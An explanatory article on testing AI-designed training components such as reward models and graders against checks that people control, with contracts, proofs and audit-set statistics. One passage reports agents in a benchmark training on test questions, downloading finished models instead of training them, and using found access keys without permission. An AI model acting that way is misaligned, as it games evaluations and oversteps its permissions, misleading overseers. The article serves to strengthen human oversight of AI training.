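# Acceptance testing of AI-designed training components against human-held checks

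## AI-designed parts of a training process and who tests them

Training an AI system requires examples to learn from, a program that scores the system's attempts, and a rule that turns those scores into changes in the system. Engineers used to build all of these themselves, but they can now ask another AI system to design one and leave the others unchanged. In acceptance testing, people run the new part on their own material before using it in training and compare the result with a pass mark they set beforehand, much as a buyer checks software against the contract before paying.

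A *component* is one part of a training process with a defined input and output. The *designer* is the AI system that people asked to produce it. The *interface* is the written statement of the component's inputs, its outputs, and the properties those outputs must have.

### Training with a reward

A large language model begins as a base model, a network trained to predict the next piece of text across a huge collection of documents. A base model can continue a document but makes a poor assistant, and post-training turns it into a useful one. Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, lists the main methods as supervised fine-tuning, where the model imitates example answers; training on human preferences; and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where the score comes from checking the answer.

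The model in training is the *policy*. For any prompt it assigns a probability to every possible output, and training shifts those probabilities. To shift them towards answers people like, developers first collect preference data: someone reads two answers to the same question and marks the better one. No team can pay people to read the millions of answers a policy produces in training, so developers fit a *reward model* to the recorded choices. It takes a question and an answer and returns a number, r. The usual fit rests on a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

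P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Fitting adjusts the network to make people's choices as probable as possible. The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so a single score has no meaning on its own.

For some tasks, a program can do a simpler check, such as comparing the final number in a mathematics answer with the known solution or running code against tests. A *grader* is any program or model that passes or fails an output during training. Many papers call it a verifier.

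Reinforcement learning then runs as a loop. The policy produces several answers to a prompt, the reward model or grader scores each one, and the training algorithm changes the policy's weights so that the better-scoring answers become more likely. Then the loop starts again with the changed policy. Developers often subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, so that the quantity they maximise is

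average reward − β × (distance from the starting model)

where β sets how much drift costs. A small β and a long run mean high *optimisation pressure*: training pushes the policy hard towards whatever scores well. That matters for testing, because the loop has no access to what people wanted, only to the scores. If a grader passes a wrong answer (an *accepted error*), the algorithm makes that answer more likely, exactly as it would a right one.

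### The parts an AI can design

The loop can be divided into several parts. The table lists components that an AI can design, with one property that people might require of each.

| Component | Takes in | Gives back | A property people might require |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | A question and an answer | A number | The better of two answers gets the higher number |
| Grader | A task and an output | Pass or fail | Wrong answers fail |
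| Data filter | A training example | Keep or drop | Examples with wrong answers drop out |
| Data generator | A topic or a sample problem | New training examples | Each problem has a correct solution attached |
| Sampling rule | A prompt and the current policy | Outputs to score | The outputs resemble those of the finished model in use |
| Loss function | The policy's probabilities, with scores or preferences | A number that training lowers | The number falls as the policy moves towards better answers |

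Some of these parts can replace others. For instance, direct preference optimisation replaces a separate reward model with a loss function computed on the preference pairs.

AI agents already make choices at all these points. In *RSI-Prime*, Zheng, Ye and colleagues (2026) collected 350 runs in which agents trained models. They sorted about 90,000 of the agents' decisions into 20 types, including sample filtering, sample generation, data source selection and learning objective. Data preparation made up 27% of the decisions. A language model rated 7.6% of all decisions as problematic, compared with 12.8% of data source choices. These runs had already passed a filter for rule-following and for a substantial gain in the trained model.

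A single component can strongly affect the result of training. In *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo*, Gao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained the same model on recorded work sessions filtered in different ways. The model scored 30.7 on their test of post-training skill when the sessions were filtered only for sound behaviour, 26.1 when filtered only for successful outcomes, and 53.3 when filtered for both.

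### From reward code to whole training runs

In 2023, AI designed small, easily identified parts of a training process. In Eureka, for example, a language model wrote the reward code for simulated robots. By 2026, researchers were handing entire post-training projects to AI systems, and Anthropic had assigned AI agents to alignment research.

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) is the standard measure of this ability. It gives an agent a small base model, a target benchmark such as a set of competition mathematics problems, one H100 graphics processor and ten hours, but no starter code or training data. In March 2026 the best agent averaged 23.2% across four base models and seven benchmarks. The untouched base models averaged 7.5% and the versions post-trained by their makers averaged 51.1%, so the agent closed about 36% of the gap. Zheng and colleagues record that on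 5 November 2026 the leading agent on a revised test with six benchmarks scored 53.7 with one of those base models, Qwen3-4B. The untouched model scored 15.5 and its maker's version 61.2, so the agent closed about 83% of the gap. The two percentages cover different sets of models and tasks, but agents have clearly improved.

A larger budget closed the rest of the gap. In *Athanor* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, October 2026), four Claude Opus 5.5 agents, with eight graphics processors each, worked as a team for 104 hours. They produced a single general-purpose model that scored 67.3 on the suite of tasks they could see and 48.2 on a suite they did not know existed. The maker's own instruction-tuned release scored 66.5 and 47.9, so the averages were level within the margin of error. The agents' model was well ahead of that release on multi-step action but well behind it on logic puzzles, and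 the maker's reasoning models still beat it.

People had supplied the agents with working code for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and merging models. The agents designed the data mixtures, the merging recipes and a new sampling rule. One agent noticed that its model repeated itself when it always picked the most probable next word, as the evaluator required on most tasks. Reinforcement learning trained the model only on randomly sampled answers, which rarely had this problem. The agent changed the sampling so that a quarter of the training answers were generated by always picking the most probable next word. The score rose from 49.7 to 57.3.

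### Why hand over one part and keep the rest

Nobody can tell from the two scores how much of that gain came from the sampling rule, because the agent had rebuilt its set of training problems at the same time. *TrainExplorer* (2026), a system of cooperating agents for post-training, addresses this by splitting data processing and training into components, each with a contract for data formats and fields, and changing only one per experiment. On the smallest of its four base models, the system scored 37.8 with this separation and 34.2 without it. Changing one component at a time also helps people who did not write the component. If training goes wrong after a change, they know where to look first and can put the old component back.

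Testing a component alone can also save time. In the campaign that Zhou and colleagues ran, the median reinforcement-learning job took 1.6 hours, each agent's first full fine-tuning took between 4.4 and 8.5 hours, and each evaluation of a finished model added 26 minutes. A reward model can usually score a thousand pairs of answers in minutes. A team that tests the component alone can reject a bad one before the training run starts and a policy learns from its mistakes.

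Parts of a training process interact, and a designer confined to one of them cannot make adjustments that span several. Zhou and colleagues found in earlier versions of their system that requiring a fixed form for each recipe and approval for each experiment held strong agents back more than it helped. People who delegate a single component probably give up some performance to get a part they can test. How worthwhile this is depends on how much they can learn from the test.

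### Three questions that are easy to run together

An acceptance test directly checks whether a component meets its interface. If the interface requires a data filter to remove examples with wrong answers, people can give it examples whose answers they have checked and count how many of the wrong ones it removes. They have reason to do this themselves, because the agents in *Athanor* caught faults of format, length and difficulty in their training data but rarely verified that the answers were correct. The agents dropped 1,093 rows that could not be scored, but never ran a filter they had planned for answers that looked like noise. A contract of the kind *TrainExplorer* uses, which fixes formats and fields, would let rows with wrong answers through.

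A component can meet its written specification exactly and still be the wrong thing to train on. IFEval, a common benchmark of instruction following, uses only instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. Zhou and colleagues point out that such constraints cover only part of instruction following. A grader built to that specification could apply it correctly every time, and a policy trained with that grader might still ignore the tone or purpose of a request. More labelled examples of the same kind would not expose the gap, because the labels would follow the same specification.

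*Is the trained model good?* A component that does well in tests may not produce a better model. *RewardBench 2*, which introduces a benchmark for reward models, reports that progress in evaluating them has not brought matching gains in the tasks they are used for. Scores inside training can also mislead. A September 2026 post on Scale Labs' *Research to Advance AI* page describes training in which the judge's scores keep rising while the true quality of the outputs falls. A good final model, in turn, does not show that every part used to train it was sound. The *Athanor* model matched its maker's release although nobody had checked most of the answers in its training data, and the problematic decisions in *RSI-Prime* came from successful runs.

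People therefore need a separate answer to each question. The choice of interface comes first and depends on human judgement about what the system is for. The component test comes next, before training, and the model evaluation comes after training.

### What makes a check human-held

A *human-held check* is a test in which people control the data, labels and pass mark, and the designer cannot see or change them. Who runs the machine matters too, because anyone who can alter the testing program can alter the result.

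The benchmarks in *PostTrainBench* are public and the agents had internet access, so only a rule barred them from training on the test questions, and some broke it. Rank and colleagues also caught agents downloading a finished model instead of training one, and using access keys they found to generate data without permission. They had a language model check each run for cheating, and gave cheating runs the base model's score. Withholding the test questions from the designer removes the need to check whether it trained on them. An *audit set* is a set of examples that people have labelled and withheld from the designer to estimate how often a component is right.

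Withheld questions are of limited use if the AI designer or a closely related model supplies the answers, because a blind spot they share will not show up as an error. In *RSI-Prime*, GLM-5.3 labelled decisions as sound or unsound, and the researchers then trained GLM-5.3 on the decisions it had approved. People audited the labels separately, and this audit ties such a process to human judgement.

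People have to set the pass mark before they see a result. Otherwise, if a component scores 83%, they may think that 82% would have been a reasonable requirement. Zhou and colleagues decided in advance how they would select the team's final model and which suite would give the reported result.

In *Athanor*, the evaluator ran outside the agents' sandbox, and the agents could not modify it. A delivered component is itself a program that runs during the test, so people should also give it the questions and candidate answers without the labels, on a computer with no network connection and no other copy of the audit set.

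By this standard, the development suite in *Athanor* was not human-held. The agents could not change it, but they received every score and every graded answer from it. They did not see the held-out suite until the campaign was over. The paper allows either a person or an agent acting for a person to run the held-out suite. If an agent runs it, the check remains human-held only as long as people control what that agent can alter and what it can pass on to the designer.

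### A reward model on trial

Suppose a team is training an assistant to answer questions. The team's engineers built and understand the current reward model, the *baseline*. Given two answers to the same question, the baseline scores the better one higher in 78% of pairs, compared with 50% for random guessing. The team asks an AI system to design a replacement and keeps the policy, prompts and training algorithm the same.

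The interface requires the component to take a question and an answer and return a number, with the better of two answers receiving the higher number. The team sets the pass mark at 85%. The component must beat the baseline's 78%, not just match it, because the team would be replacing a part it understands with one it does not. Reaching 85% means cutting the share of wrong choices from 22% to 15%, or by about a third.

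For the test, people have labelled 1,000 pairs of answers. The designer has the interface and a separate set of preference data, but has never had access to these pairs. The team runs the delivered reward model on its own machine, records which answer in each pair scores higher, and only then compares the results with the labels. The baseline would probably get about 780 right. If the new reward model gets at least 850 right, it goes into training; otherwise, the team keeps the baseline.

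## Writing an interface that can be tested

The interface in the reward-model example requires only that the better of two answers gets the higher number. A program that takes a minute per answer would meet that requirement, as would one that works only on short answers. The interface also doesn't specify who decides which answer is better, or on what questions. The team has to settle these points before the designer starts work, or it will have no fair way to test what the designer delivers.

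### Contracts between parts of a program

Programmers face the same problem whenever their code relies on code someone else wrote. *Applying “Design by Contract”* (Meyer, 1992) treats the relation between two pieces of software as a business contract, and illustrates it with a courier service in Paris. The customer must hand over a package of at most 5 kg, with no side longer than 2 metres, and pay 100 francs. The courier must then deliver it within four hours, but owes the customer nothing if the package weighs 10 kg.

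In software, the caller is the code that makes a request, and the called code carries it out. A *precondition* is what the caller must guarantee, and a *postcondition* is what the called code must guarantee in return. In *Design by Contract* (Venners, 2003), an interview, Meyer gives the example of a routine that computes square roots. The precondition is that the number is not negative, and the postcondition is that the result matches the true root to within a stated precision. If the precondition fails, the bug is in the caller. If the precondition holds and the postcondition fails, the bug is in the routine.

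The training loop calls the component, so the team that runs the loop is responsible for meeting the preconditions. Suppose a reward model's interface limits answers to 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), but during training the policy starts writing answers of 5,000 tokens, which the reward model scores far too high. The team, not the designer, has broken the contract. It can cut off long answers, or widen the precondition and test the component again. Meyer notes that a stronger precondition makes the supplier's job easier and the client's harder. Meeting a precondition is hard in training because optimisation pressure can push the policy into writing answers that the contract excludes.

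In Meyer's account, a contract also protects the supplier by stating the minimum it must deliver. A designer that aims to pass the tests has no reason to supply a property that the team left out of the contract. Meyer assumes honest parties and advises programmers not to check the same condition twice. A team doing acceptance testing keeps his division of duties but checks the postconditions itself, whatever the designer reports.

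Writing a rule down helps people and programs find violations of it. *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic had Claude Mythos 5 look for 21 known bugs in open-source software. The model found 11 by reviewing the source code alone, and 20 when the researchers also gave it the rule that the code was supposed to obey. With a second method, in which the model tried to argue informally that the code was correct, it found 8 bugs without the rule and all 21 with it. A team writing an interface would probably gain less, because the researchers already knew which rule each bug broke.

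### Four kinds of clause

Some clauses of an interface are easy to settle before use and others are impossible, depending mostly on what the clause is about.

| Kind of clause | Example | What could settle it before use |
|---|---|---|
| Form | The score lies between −10 and 10 | Reading the code, or a proof |
| Relation between outputs | Swapping two answers reverses the verdict | Reading, if the design guarantees it; otherwise enumeration of a short list of inputs, or sampling to estimate a rate |
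| Average over a named distribution | Right on 85% of pairs from a stated source | Sampling with labels, or enumeration if the component will only ever meet a small, fixed set of inputs |
| Universal claim | Never rewards a fabricated citation | A proof, if the claim has a mathematical statement; otherwise a counterexample can refute it and nothing can establish it |

A line of ordinary code after the network can force every score into the range. Reading that line is enough to check the clause, whereas nobody can predict the scores by reading billions of network weights. The code must also handle "not a number", a special value that a network can return when a calculation overflows. Clauses about run time need more careful wording. In the interview, Meyer asks whether a promised response time is a minimum, a maximum or an average, and if an average, over what statistical distribution. "Scores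 an answer in 50 milliseconds" could be a claim about every answer or about the average until the team specifies which.

Clauses about relations compare outputs with each other, so people can test them without knowing the right answer. Take a judge that reads answers A and B together and returns a number f(A, B), positive if it prefers A. The order of the answers may sway it. The team can remove the problem by running the judge in both orders and using

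s(A, B) = f(A, B) − f(B, A)

If a judge compares two answers using s(A, B) = f(A, B) − f(B, A), swapping the answers gives s(B, A) = f(B, A) − f(A, B) = −s(A, B). The verdict therefore reverses for every pair that isn't tied, as long as f returns the same number for the same input, and people can confirm this by reading one line of code. Swapping leaves a tie unchanged, so the interface has to state how ties count. A judge can pass this check and still give wrong verdicts, for example by always preferring the longer answer.

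An average is meaningful only if the team names the distribution it is taken over. A reward model that is right on 95% of easy pairs and 65% of hard ones averages 85% and passes if two thirds of the pairs are easy, but averages 80% and fails if only half are. The clause therefore has to name the source of the questions, the model that wrote the answers and the people who decide which answer is better. The team can then estimate the average from a sample of pairs, with a margin of error that depends on the size of the sample. If a data filter will run only once, over 5,000 examples, people could check every decision and the team would not need an estimate.

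*Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) contrasts the "forall" claims that proofs make with the "exists" claims that tests make. One fabricated citation that earns a reward refutes the universal clause in the table, but a thousand correct rejections don't prove it. Testing every input is infeasible, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^50 different ten-token answers.

The team can use a narrower clause instead, such as "no positive score for an answer that cites a title missing from this library catalogue". A short, human-readable program placed after the reward model can enforce this. An answer that credits a real paper with a finding it does not contain would still pass this check.

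### The reward model's full interface

The team could give its designer the interface below. The first clause is a precondition the team must meet, and the rest are requirements the component must meet.

| Clause | Kind | What could settle it before use |
|---|---|---|
| Each input is one question and one answer, in English, each at most 2,000 tokens long | Form | A program of the team's that turns away anything else |
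| The component returns one number between −10 and 10 | Form | Reading the code |
| It scores 1,000 answers of the maximum length within five minutes on the team's machine | Form | A timed run |
| Swapping two answers reverses the verdict | Relation | Reading the code, which scores each answer alone |
| A blank line at the end of an answer changes its score by less than 0.1 | Relation | Sampling, without labels |
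| For pairs of answers that the starting policy wrote to last month's user questions, the answer that at least two of three labellers prefer scores higher in at least 85% of pairs, with ties counted as errors | Average | Sampling: at least 850 of the 1,000 labelled pairs |
| A fabricated citation never raises an answer's score | Universal | Nothing; a counterexample can only refute it |
| The 85% also holds for answers that the policy writes late in training | Average | Nothing, because those answers do not exist yet |

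The clause with the labellers comes closest to what the team wants, and it is the only one that needs labels. The last two clauses matter just as much in use. No test before training can show that they hold, but the team should still keep them in the interface, because otherwise someone may later assume that a pass covers them. Keles similarly asks people who announce "formally verified software" to name the properties they verified.

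### Meeting every clause and missing the purpose

Engineers use *verification* to mean checking whether a product meets its specification, and *validation* to mean checking whether a product built to that specification serves its purpose. An acceptance test verifies a component, while the team validates the interface by asking whether they would want to train on a component that met every clause.

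Suppose the three labellers have two minutes per pair and cannot look anything up, so on medical or legal questions they tend to choose the answer that sounds more certain. The new reward model matches their choices on 88% of pairs and meets all the other clauses. A policy trained on it still learns to sound certain when it is guessing.

The team met the precondition and the component met the postconditions, so neither has a bug by Meyer's rule, and the fault is in the interface. The team has to change how the labellers work, perhaps by giving them reference material and ten minutes per pair, and then collect the labels again.

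Exact mathematical language does not remove this gap. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, describe an AI system that translated informal mathematics into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. Researchers gave it the deliberately false step "if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51" (the correct value is 9 × 5 = 45). The system made x a natural number in its translation. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, and an if-then statement whose condition is never met counts as true in logic, so a checker would accept a proof of the translated statement.

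Tolmach and Klaus also cite a study in which 89.5% of an agent's Lean statements compiled but only 60.5% expressed the intended meaning. In another study, language models judging program specifications missed a quarter of the faults. A team that lets the designer draft the interface therefore has to read every clause itself.

### What formal proof can settle

A proof can settle a claim about every input to a program, if people can state the claim mathematically. Such proofs used to take experts years. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem.

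The libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of generated inputs and watch for crashes. РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* reports that Claude turned these tests into mathematical specifications and then wrote proofs that 239 entry points into the libraries would not crash under stated conditions. Rocq, a separate proof checker, confirmed that the proofs matched the specifications. When Claude found a bug, it repaired the code and proved the repaired version. One bug, in an image decoder, appeared only with about 64 MB of input and more than 2 GB of memory, which helps explain why ordinary tests had missed it.

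The proofs cover only single-threaded programs for RISC-V processors, running in a mathematical model of Linux. They also cover only the properties in the specifications, so a library proved never to crash can still return the wrong answer.

Proofs suit acceptance testing because people do not have to trust whoever wrote them. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that a small checking program rejects any invalid proof, even if a language model made up half the steps. The designer can therefore supply the proof, as long as people control the checker and the statement being proved.

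Google DeepMind divided the work in roughly this way when it verified the core cryptographic code of the Signal messaging service, a project that Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026) present in *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini*. According to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026), human experts reviewed every specification and AI agents wrote the proofs. Xataka's *Verificar el código de Signal era un reto que llevaba años* reports that Chaudhuri told Wired the researchers did not want AI to write both the goals and the proofs, because it would then be sitting exams it had set itself.

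People still do a large share of such a job. Libnanews' *Signal* reports that the Signal proofs assume about 26,000 lines of specifications and machine descriptions. The researchers also tested their method by putting two old bugs back into a copy of the code, and both times the system proved the altered version insecure. A team can check an acceptance test the same way, by running it on a component the team has deliberately broken.

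Several training components contain ordinary code whose properties could be proved. People could ask for a proof that a loss function computes the formula in its documentation, or that nothing a policy writes can overwrite the tests that grade it. They would still have to check that the proof applies to the code they run. Anthropic and its partners faced this problem with FlashProve, a system for proving which model produced a reply. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) notes that the developers do not promise that their paper, their Lean version and the running code all match, so someone has to read the Lean statements by hand.

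There is a more basic reason why a team cannot prove that a reward model "agrees with human judgement". *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016) describes formal verification as needing a model of the system and a mathematically specified property. The team has the whole system, as weights and code, but no such property to prove. As a simple example, Meyer says in the interview that no formal language can express that a person looking at the screen will accept a pixel as red. A programmer can require the pixel's colour values to lie in a certain range, which is usually enough, but nobody has a comparable range for "the better answer".

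Researchers who study image recognition have the same difficulty. *VERIFAI* (2019) calls formal specification "extremely difficult, if not impossible" for components that mimic human perception, a group in which it includes conversation in natural language. The substitutes that researchers have found all rely on some reference that people must check separately:

- **Labelled examples.** *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (2022) describes the usual approach, which is to prove that a network's answer stays correct when a labelled input changes slightly. Inputs far from every labelled example remain uncovered.
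- **Another network.** *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) proposes training a separate network to recognise, say, stop signs, and using it in the specification of a network that steers a car. The proof is only as good as the stop-sign network.
- **A simulator.** Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues (2019), in *CAMUS*, express safety properties over every scene that a simulator could generate. A simulator can keep a record of what it drew, but no simulator of conversations comes with a record of which answer people would prefer.

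A proof that checks a reward model against another network would show that the two models agree, but the team would still have to compare one of them with people's judgments.

### Could people build whatever they can specify?

Metz explains in *Cyber Defence* that someone must specify how an application should behave before an AI system can verify it. One objection to having AI design components to a human specification is that people who can specify a component completely have done the hard part and could build it themselves. This is true of some components. For example, a full specification of a grader that compares the last number in an answer with a known solution is nearly the program itself, so a team gains little by delegating it.

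Delegation is more useful when checking a result takes people much less work than producing it. Finding the factors of 8,051 takes some searching, but one multiplication confirms that they are 83 and 97. The Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had long failed to prove, is a far larger example. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with Claude, released a proof in about 17 million lines of Lean. *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that the organisation that develops Lean ran the checker and declared full confidence in the proof the next day.

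The reward model has no such checker, but it has a weaker form of the same advantage. A labeller with reference material can usually pick the better of two particular answers, even though nobody on the team can write a rule that does so for every pair. Three labellers who each spend ten minutes on each of 1,000 pairs need 500 hours, or about three months of one person's working time. Their labels let the team measure the reward model's agreement with human judgement without writing a complete specification, so the objection does not apply to them.

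This advantage shrinks as judging an answer requires more of the skill needed to write it. A labeller who compares two plans for a year of research may have to redo much of the thinking behind them and could still choose wrongly. Universal clauses are hard to check even when each judgement is easy, since a person can recognise one fabricated citation in minutes but cannot look for every way of disguising one. Metz similarly argues that software designers cannot anticipate everything that will go wrong once people use their software.

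Some components also produce nothing that a labeller could usefully judge. In *Athanor*, the agent's new sampling rule changed how the policy generated a quarter of its training answers. A person could have read all of those answers without learning whether the rule would improve the model. Loss functions have the same problem. People can prove that the code computes a formula and check on examples that the loss falls as the policy moves towards better answers, but they need a training run to find out whether the formula is good to train on. A small trial run takes less compute than a full one, but it still puts the component into use.

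## Audit sets labelled by people

Suppose the designer's reward model gives the higher score to the answer that people preferred in 870 of the team's 1,000 labelled pairs, which clears the pass mark of 850. In training, the model will score millions of answers that nobody has labelled. The team can use the audit set to estimate how often the model will be right on those, provided that the team drew the pairs at random from the source named in the interface and the designer never saw them.

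### From 870 correct pairs to a bound

Let p be the share of all pairs in that source on which the component agrees with the labels. Each random pair then works like the toss of a biased coin that comes up "right" with probability p, and the number of right answers in n tosses follows the binomial distribution. If the team observes a share p̂, the standard error is

√(p̂ × (1 − p̂) / n)

For samples of this size, the interval p̂ ± 1.96 standard errors contains p in about 95% of audits. Here the standard error is √(0.87 × 0.13 / 1,000), or 1.06 percentage points, so the interval runs from 84.9% to 89.1%.

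The team only needs to rule out a low accuracy, so it can put the whole 5% risk on one side. The lower bound is then 87 − 1.645 × 1.06, or 85.3%. The team can report with 95% confidence that the component agrees with the labels on more than 85% of pairs from this source. The 95% refers to the method, which gives a bound above the true figure in about one audit in twenty.

This is a bound on an average, so a reward model could meet it and still be wrong on every question about drug doses, if those make up 2% of the source. The bound also holds only for the source the team sampled, and it weakens if the team tries several components on the same pairs. It does not measure how good a model the component will train.

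The formula assumes that the pairs are independent. Suppose the team had collected only 100 questions and labelled ten pairs for each. A component that misinterprets a question tends to get several of that question's pairs wrong. If the correlation between pairs on the same question is 0.2, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, and the 1,000 labels give only as much precision as about 357 independent ones. The lower bound drops to 84%.

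When a component makes no errors in the sample, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which is far too low. The team can instead calculate an upper bound on the true error rate e. The chance of n correct decisions in a row is (1 − e)^n, and setting this to 5% gives e ≈ 3/n, known as the rule of three. If a grader rejects all 300 wrong answers in a random sample, the team can be 95% confident that it accepts fewer than 1% of wrong answers. To lower the bound to one in 10,000, the grader would have to reject all the wrong answers in a sample of 30,000. If three labellers each spend ten minutes on each answer, labelling that sample takes 15,000 hours.

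### Where to put the pass mark

A team that judges a component from a sample can reject a good one or accept a bad one. Manufacturers and their customers face the same two risks when they inspect part of a delivery. The *acceptance sampling manual* calls the chance of rejecting acceptable quality the producer's risk and the chance of accepting unacceptable quality the consumer's risk.

An operating curve shows the chance of accepting a delivery for each possible true share of defective items. *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve*, from the statistics handbook of the US standards agency NIST, uses the example plan (52, 3), in which an inspector checks 52 items and accepts the delivery if at most 3 are defective. By the binomial formula, the chance of acceptance is 98% if 2% of the delivery's items are defective, 74% if 5% are, and 22% if 10% are.

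The same calculation for the reward model shows how much depends on the pass mark.

| True agreement with the labels | Chance of passing at 850 of 1,000 | Chance of passing at 870 of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 83% | 5% | under 0.1% |
| 84% | 21% | 0.5% |
| 85% | 52% | 4% |
| 86% | 83% | 19% |
| 87% | 97% | 52% |
| 88% | over 99% | 85% |
| 89% | over 99% | 98% |

With a pass mark of 850, a component whose true figure is 84% passes about one time in five. A team that wants to be confident that the true figure is at least 85% has to set the mark at about 870 before the test, and will then reject a component whose true figure is 87% nearly half the time.

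Only a larger sample reduces both risks at once. In *Using OC curves to balance cost and risk*, the user chooses an acceptable quality, a rejectable quality and a risk for each, and these four numbers determine the sample size. If the team wants at most a 5% chance of accepting a component at 85% and at most a 5% chance of rejecting one at 89%, it needs about 760 pairs. If it also wants at most a 5% chance of rejecting a component at 87%, it needs about 3,250. At half an hour per pair, labelling takes about 380 hours for the smaller sample and more than 1,600 for the larger one.

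### A person checks 177 verdicts

In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (October 2026), Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues reported an audit of graders that an AI had written. They were training a small language model to disprove false mathematical statements, which they made by taking true undergraduate theorems and dropping one assumption from each. For each statement, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a Python program that checks whether a proposed counterexample satisfies the remaining assumptions and breaks the conclusion. The collection, SYMCE, has 4,707 of these graders, and the training reward came from their verdicts.

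The researchers first planned to check the graders' code with hand-made unit tests, but abandoned the idea. The graders take shortcuts that are incomplete in theory but give the right verdict on the cases that come up. Deciding whether each shortcut matters is slow and largely subjective. A particular counterexample either works or doesn't, and the reward depends only on the verdicts. The researchers therefore sampled 177 counterexamples proposed by their trained models, of which the graders had accepted 101 and rejected 76. One researcher with graduate training in the relevant mathematics judged each one independently of the grader.

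The graders were right on 99 of the 101 acceptances and 74 of the 76 rejections. The error rate for acceptances was 2.0%, with an exact binomial 95% upper bound of 6.1%. If the true rate were 6.1%, one sample in twenty would still contain two or fewer errors. For rejections, the upper bound is about 8%. Zouak and colleagues acknowledge that 177 decisions give only a coarse bound and that using a single annotator means there is no measure of agreement.

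The share of acceptances that are wrong also depends on how good the policy is. The annotator found 76 of the 177 counterexamples invalid, and the graders had accepted two of those, or 2.6%. Suppose the graders also accept 2.6% of invalid outputs from a weaker policy that is right only 5% of the time. Of 1,000 outputs, they would accept about 49 valid ones and 25 invalid ones, so about a third of the rewards would go to invalid outputs. A team should therefore separately estimate how often the graders accept invalid outputs.

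Zouak and colleagues attribute none of the four disputed verdicts to an incorrect grader. That claim fits the two wrong rejections. In one, the model's instructions contained the wrong Python name for a matrix. In the other, the statement was still true without the dropped assumption, so no counterexample existed and the model correctly declined to give one. The claim is harder to accept for the wrong acceptances, because one of those counterexamples did not violate the conclusion, and a grader is supposed to check for that.

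The sample also came from a narrower source than the training data. All the audited graders belonged to a test set drawn from statements for which Gemini had supplied a counterexample that its own grader accepted. Of the 3,506 statements used in reinforcement learning, 2,318 had no such counterexample. The graders for those statements are probably more error-prone, and the audit's bound does not strictly apply to them.

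The audit covered only the graders' verdicts on counterexamples, so even perfect verdicts would not have exposed a fault in the formula that turned them into rewards. The researchers rewarded some models only for breaking the conclusion and gave others partial credit for each assumption satisfied. Both groups disproved false statements about equally often. When shown true theorems with the same style of prompt, the first group recognised 66% as true and the partial-credit group 33%. Under partial credit, a failed attempt earned more reward than declining to answer.

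### Three auditors, and a second opinion on the checker

*POSEIDON* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used more people and a larger sample. Its system turns scientific code repositories into training environments, each with a task, data, a reference solution and a script that grades the answer. The language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote the environments. A second model, GPT-5.5, checked them and sent back faulty ones, for up to three rounds. People audited 600 of the 97,659 environments this produced.

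At least three features of the design are worth copying:

- **Blinding.** The auditors did not see the checking model's scores, its explanations or the history of revisions, so they could not simply defer to it. None of the 600 environments had served to develop the checker.
- **Independent judgements.** Three auditors with doctorates or equivalent experience reviewed each environment, and at least one knew the field. They recorded their decisions before discussing any disagreement, and a senior auditor settled the rest.
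- **A strict rule for doubt.** Each environment had to pass seven criteria, and "uncertain" did not count as a pass. The grading script also had to reject at least two wrong answers.

The auditors passed 573 environments, or 95.5%. The usual confidence interval is about 93.5% to 97%, which would mean between 3,000 and 6,300 faulty environments in the collection. That range is approximate because the sample included at least ten environments from every combination of discipline and task type, which gives small groups more weight in the sample than they have in the collection.

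The paper's main text requires all three reviewers to approve a task, while its appendix uses a more lenient rule that counts an environment as valid if it passes after discussion. The paper also gives no rate of agreement between the auditors, so readers cannot tell how many of the 573 were clear cases.

A different problem arises when the main result comes from the designer's own checker. In *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had language models generate websites for training web agents. Only 48.6% of the tasks on the raw sites could be completed, compared with 94.8% after a loop of automated checks and repairs. But the loop used the same feasibility check that produced the 94.8% figure, so the repairs might have satisfied the check without fixing the sites.

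To find out, the researchers wrote a separate program that searches for a way to complete each task, and ran it on 720 tasks from 120 sites. It found 92.9% feasible. They also replayed 240 of the tasks by hand and completed 91.7%. With 240 tasks the margin of error is about 3.5 points either way, so this comparison alone barely separates 91.7% from the built-in check's 94.8%. But for all six ways of building the sites that they audited, the built-in check gave the highest figure and the manual replay the lowest, 3 to 4.5 points apart. The built-in check probably overstated feasibility a little, though most of the improvement was real. The system's own developers replayed the tasks, which is a weaker arrangement than the blinded review in *POSEIDON*.

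### Choosing what to label

A simple random sample is easy to defend but may waste labels. Take the earlier case of a reward model that is right on 95% of easy pairs and 65% of hard ones, with two thirds of the pairs easy. If the team samples the two groups separately, it can estimate the overall accuracy as

(2/3) × accuracy on easy pairs + (1/3) × accuracy on hard pairs

The hard pairs contribute more uncertainty, so the best split of 1,000 labels gives them about 520 instead of 333. Split in that proportion, about 730 labels give the same precision as a simple random sample of 1,000. The team also gets a separate accuracy figure for hard pairs, which can have its own pass mark in the interface.

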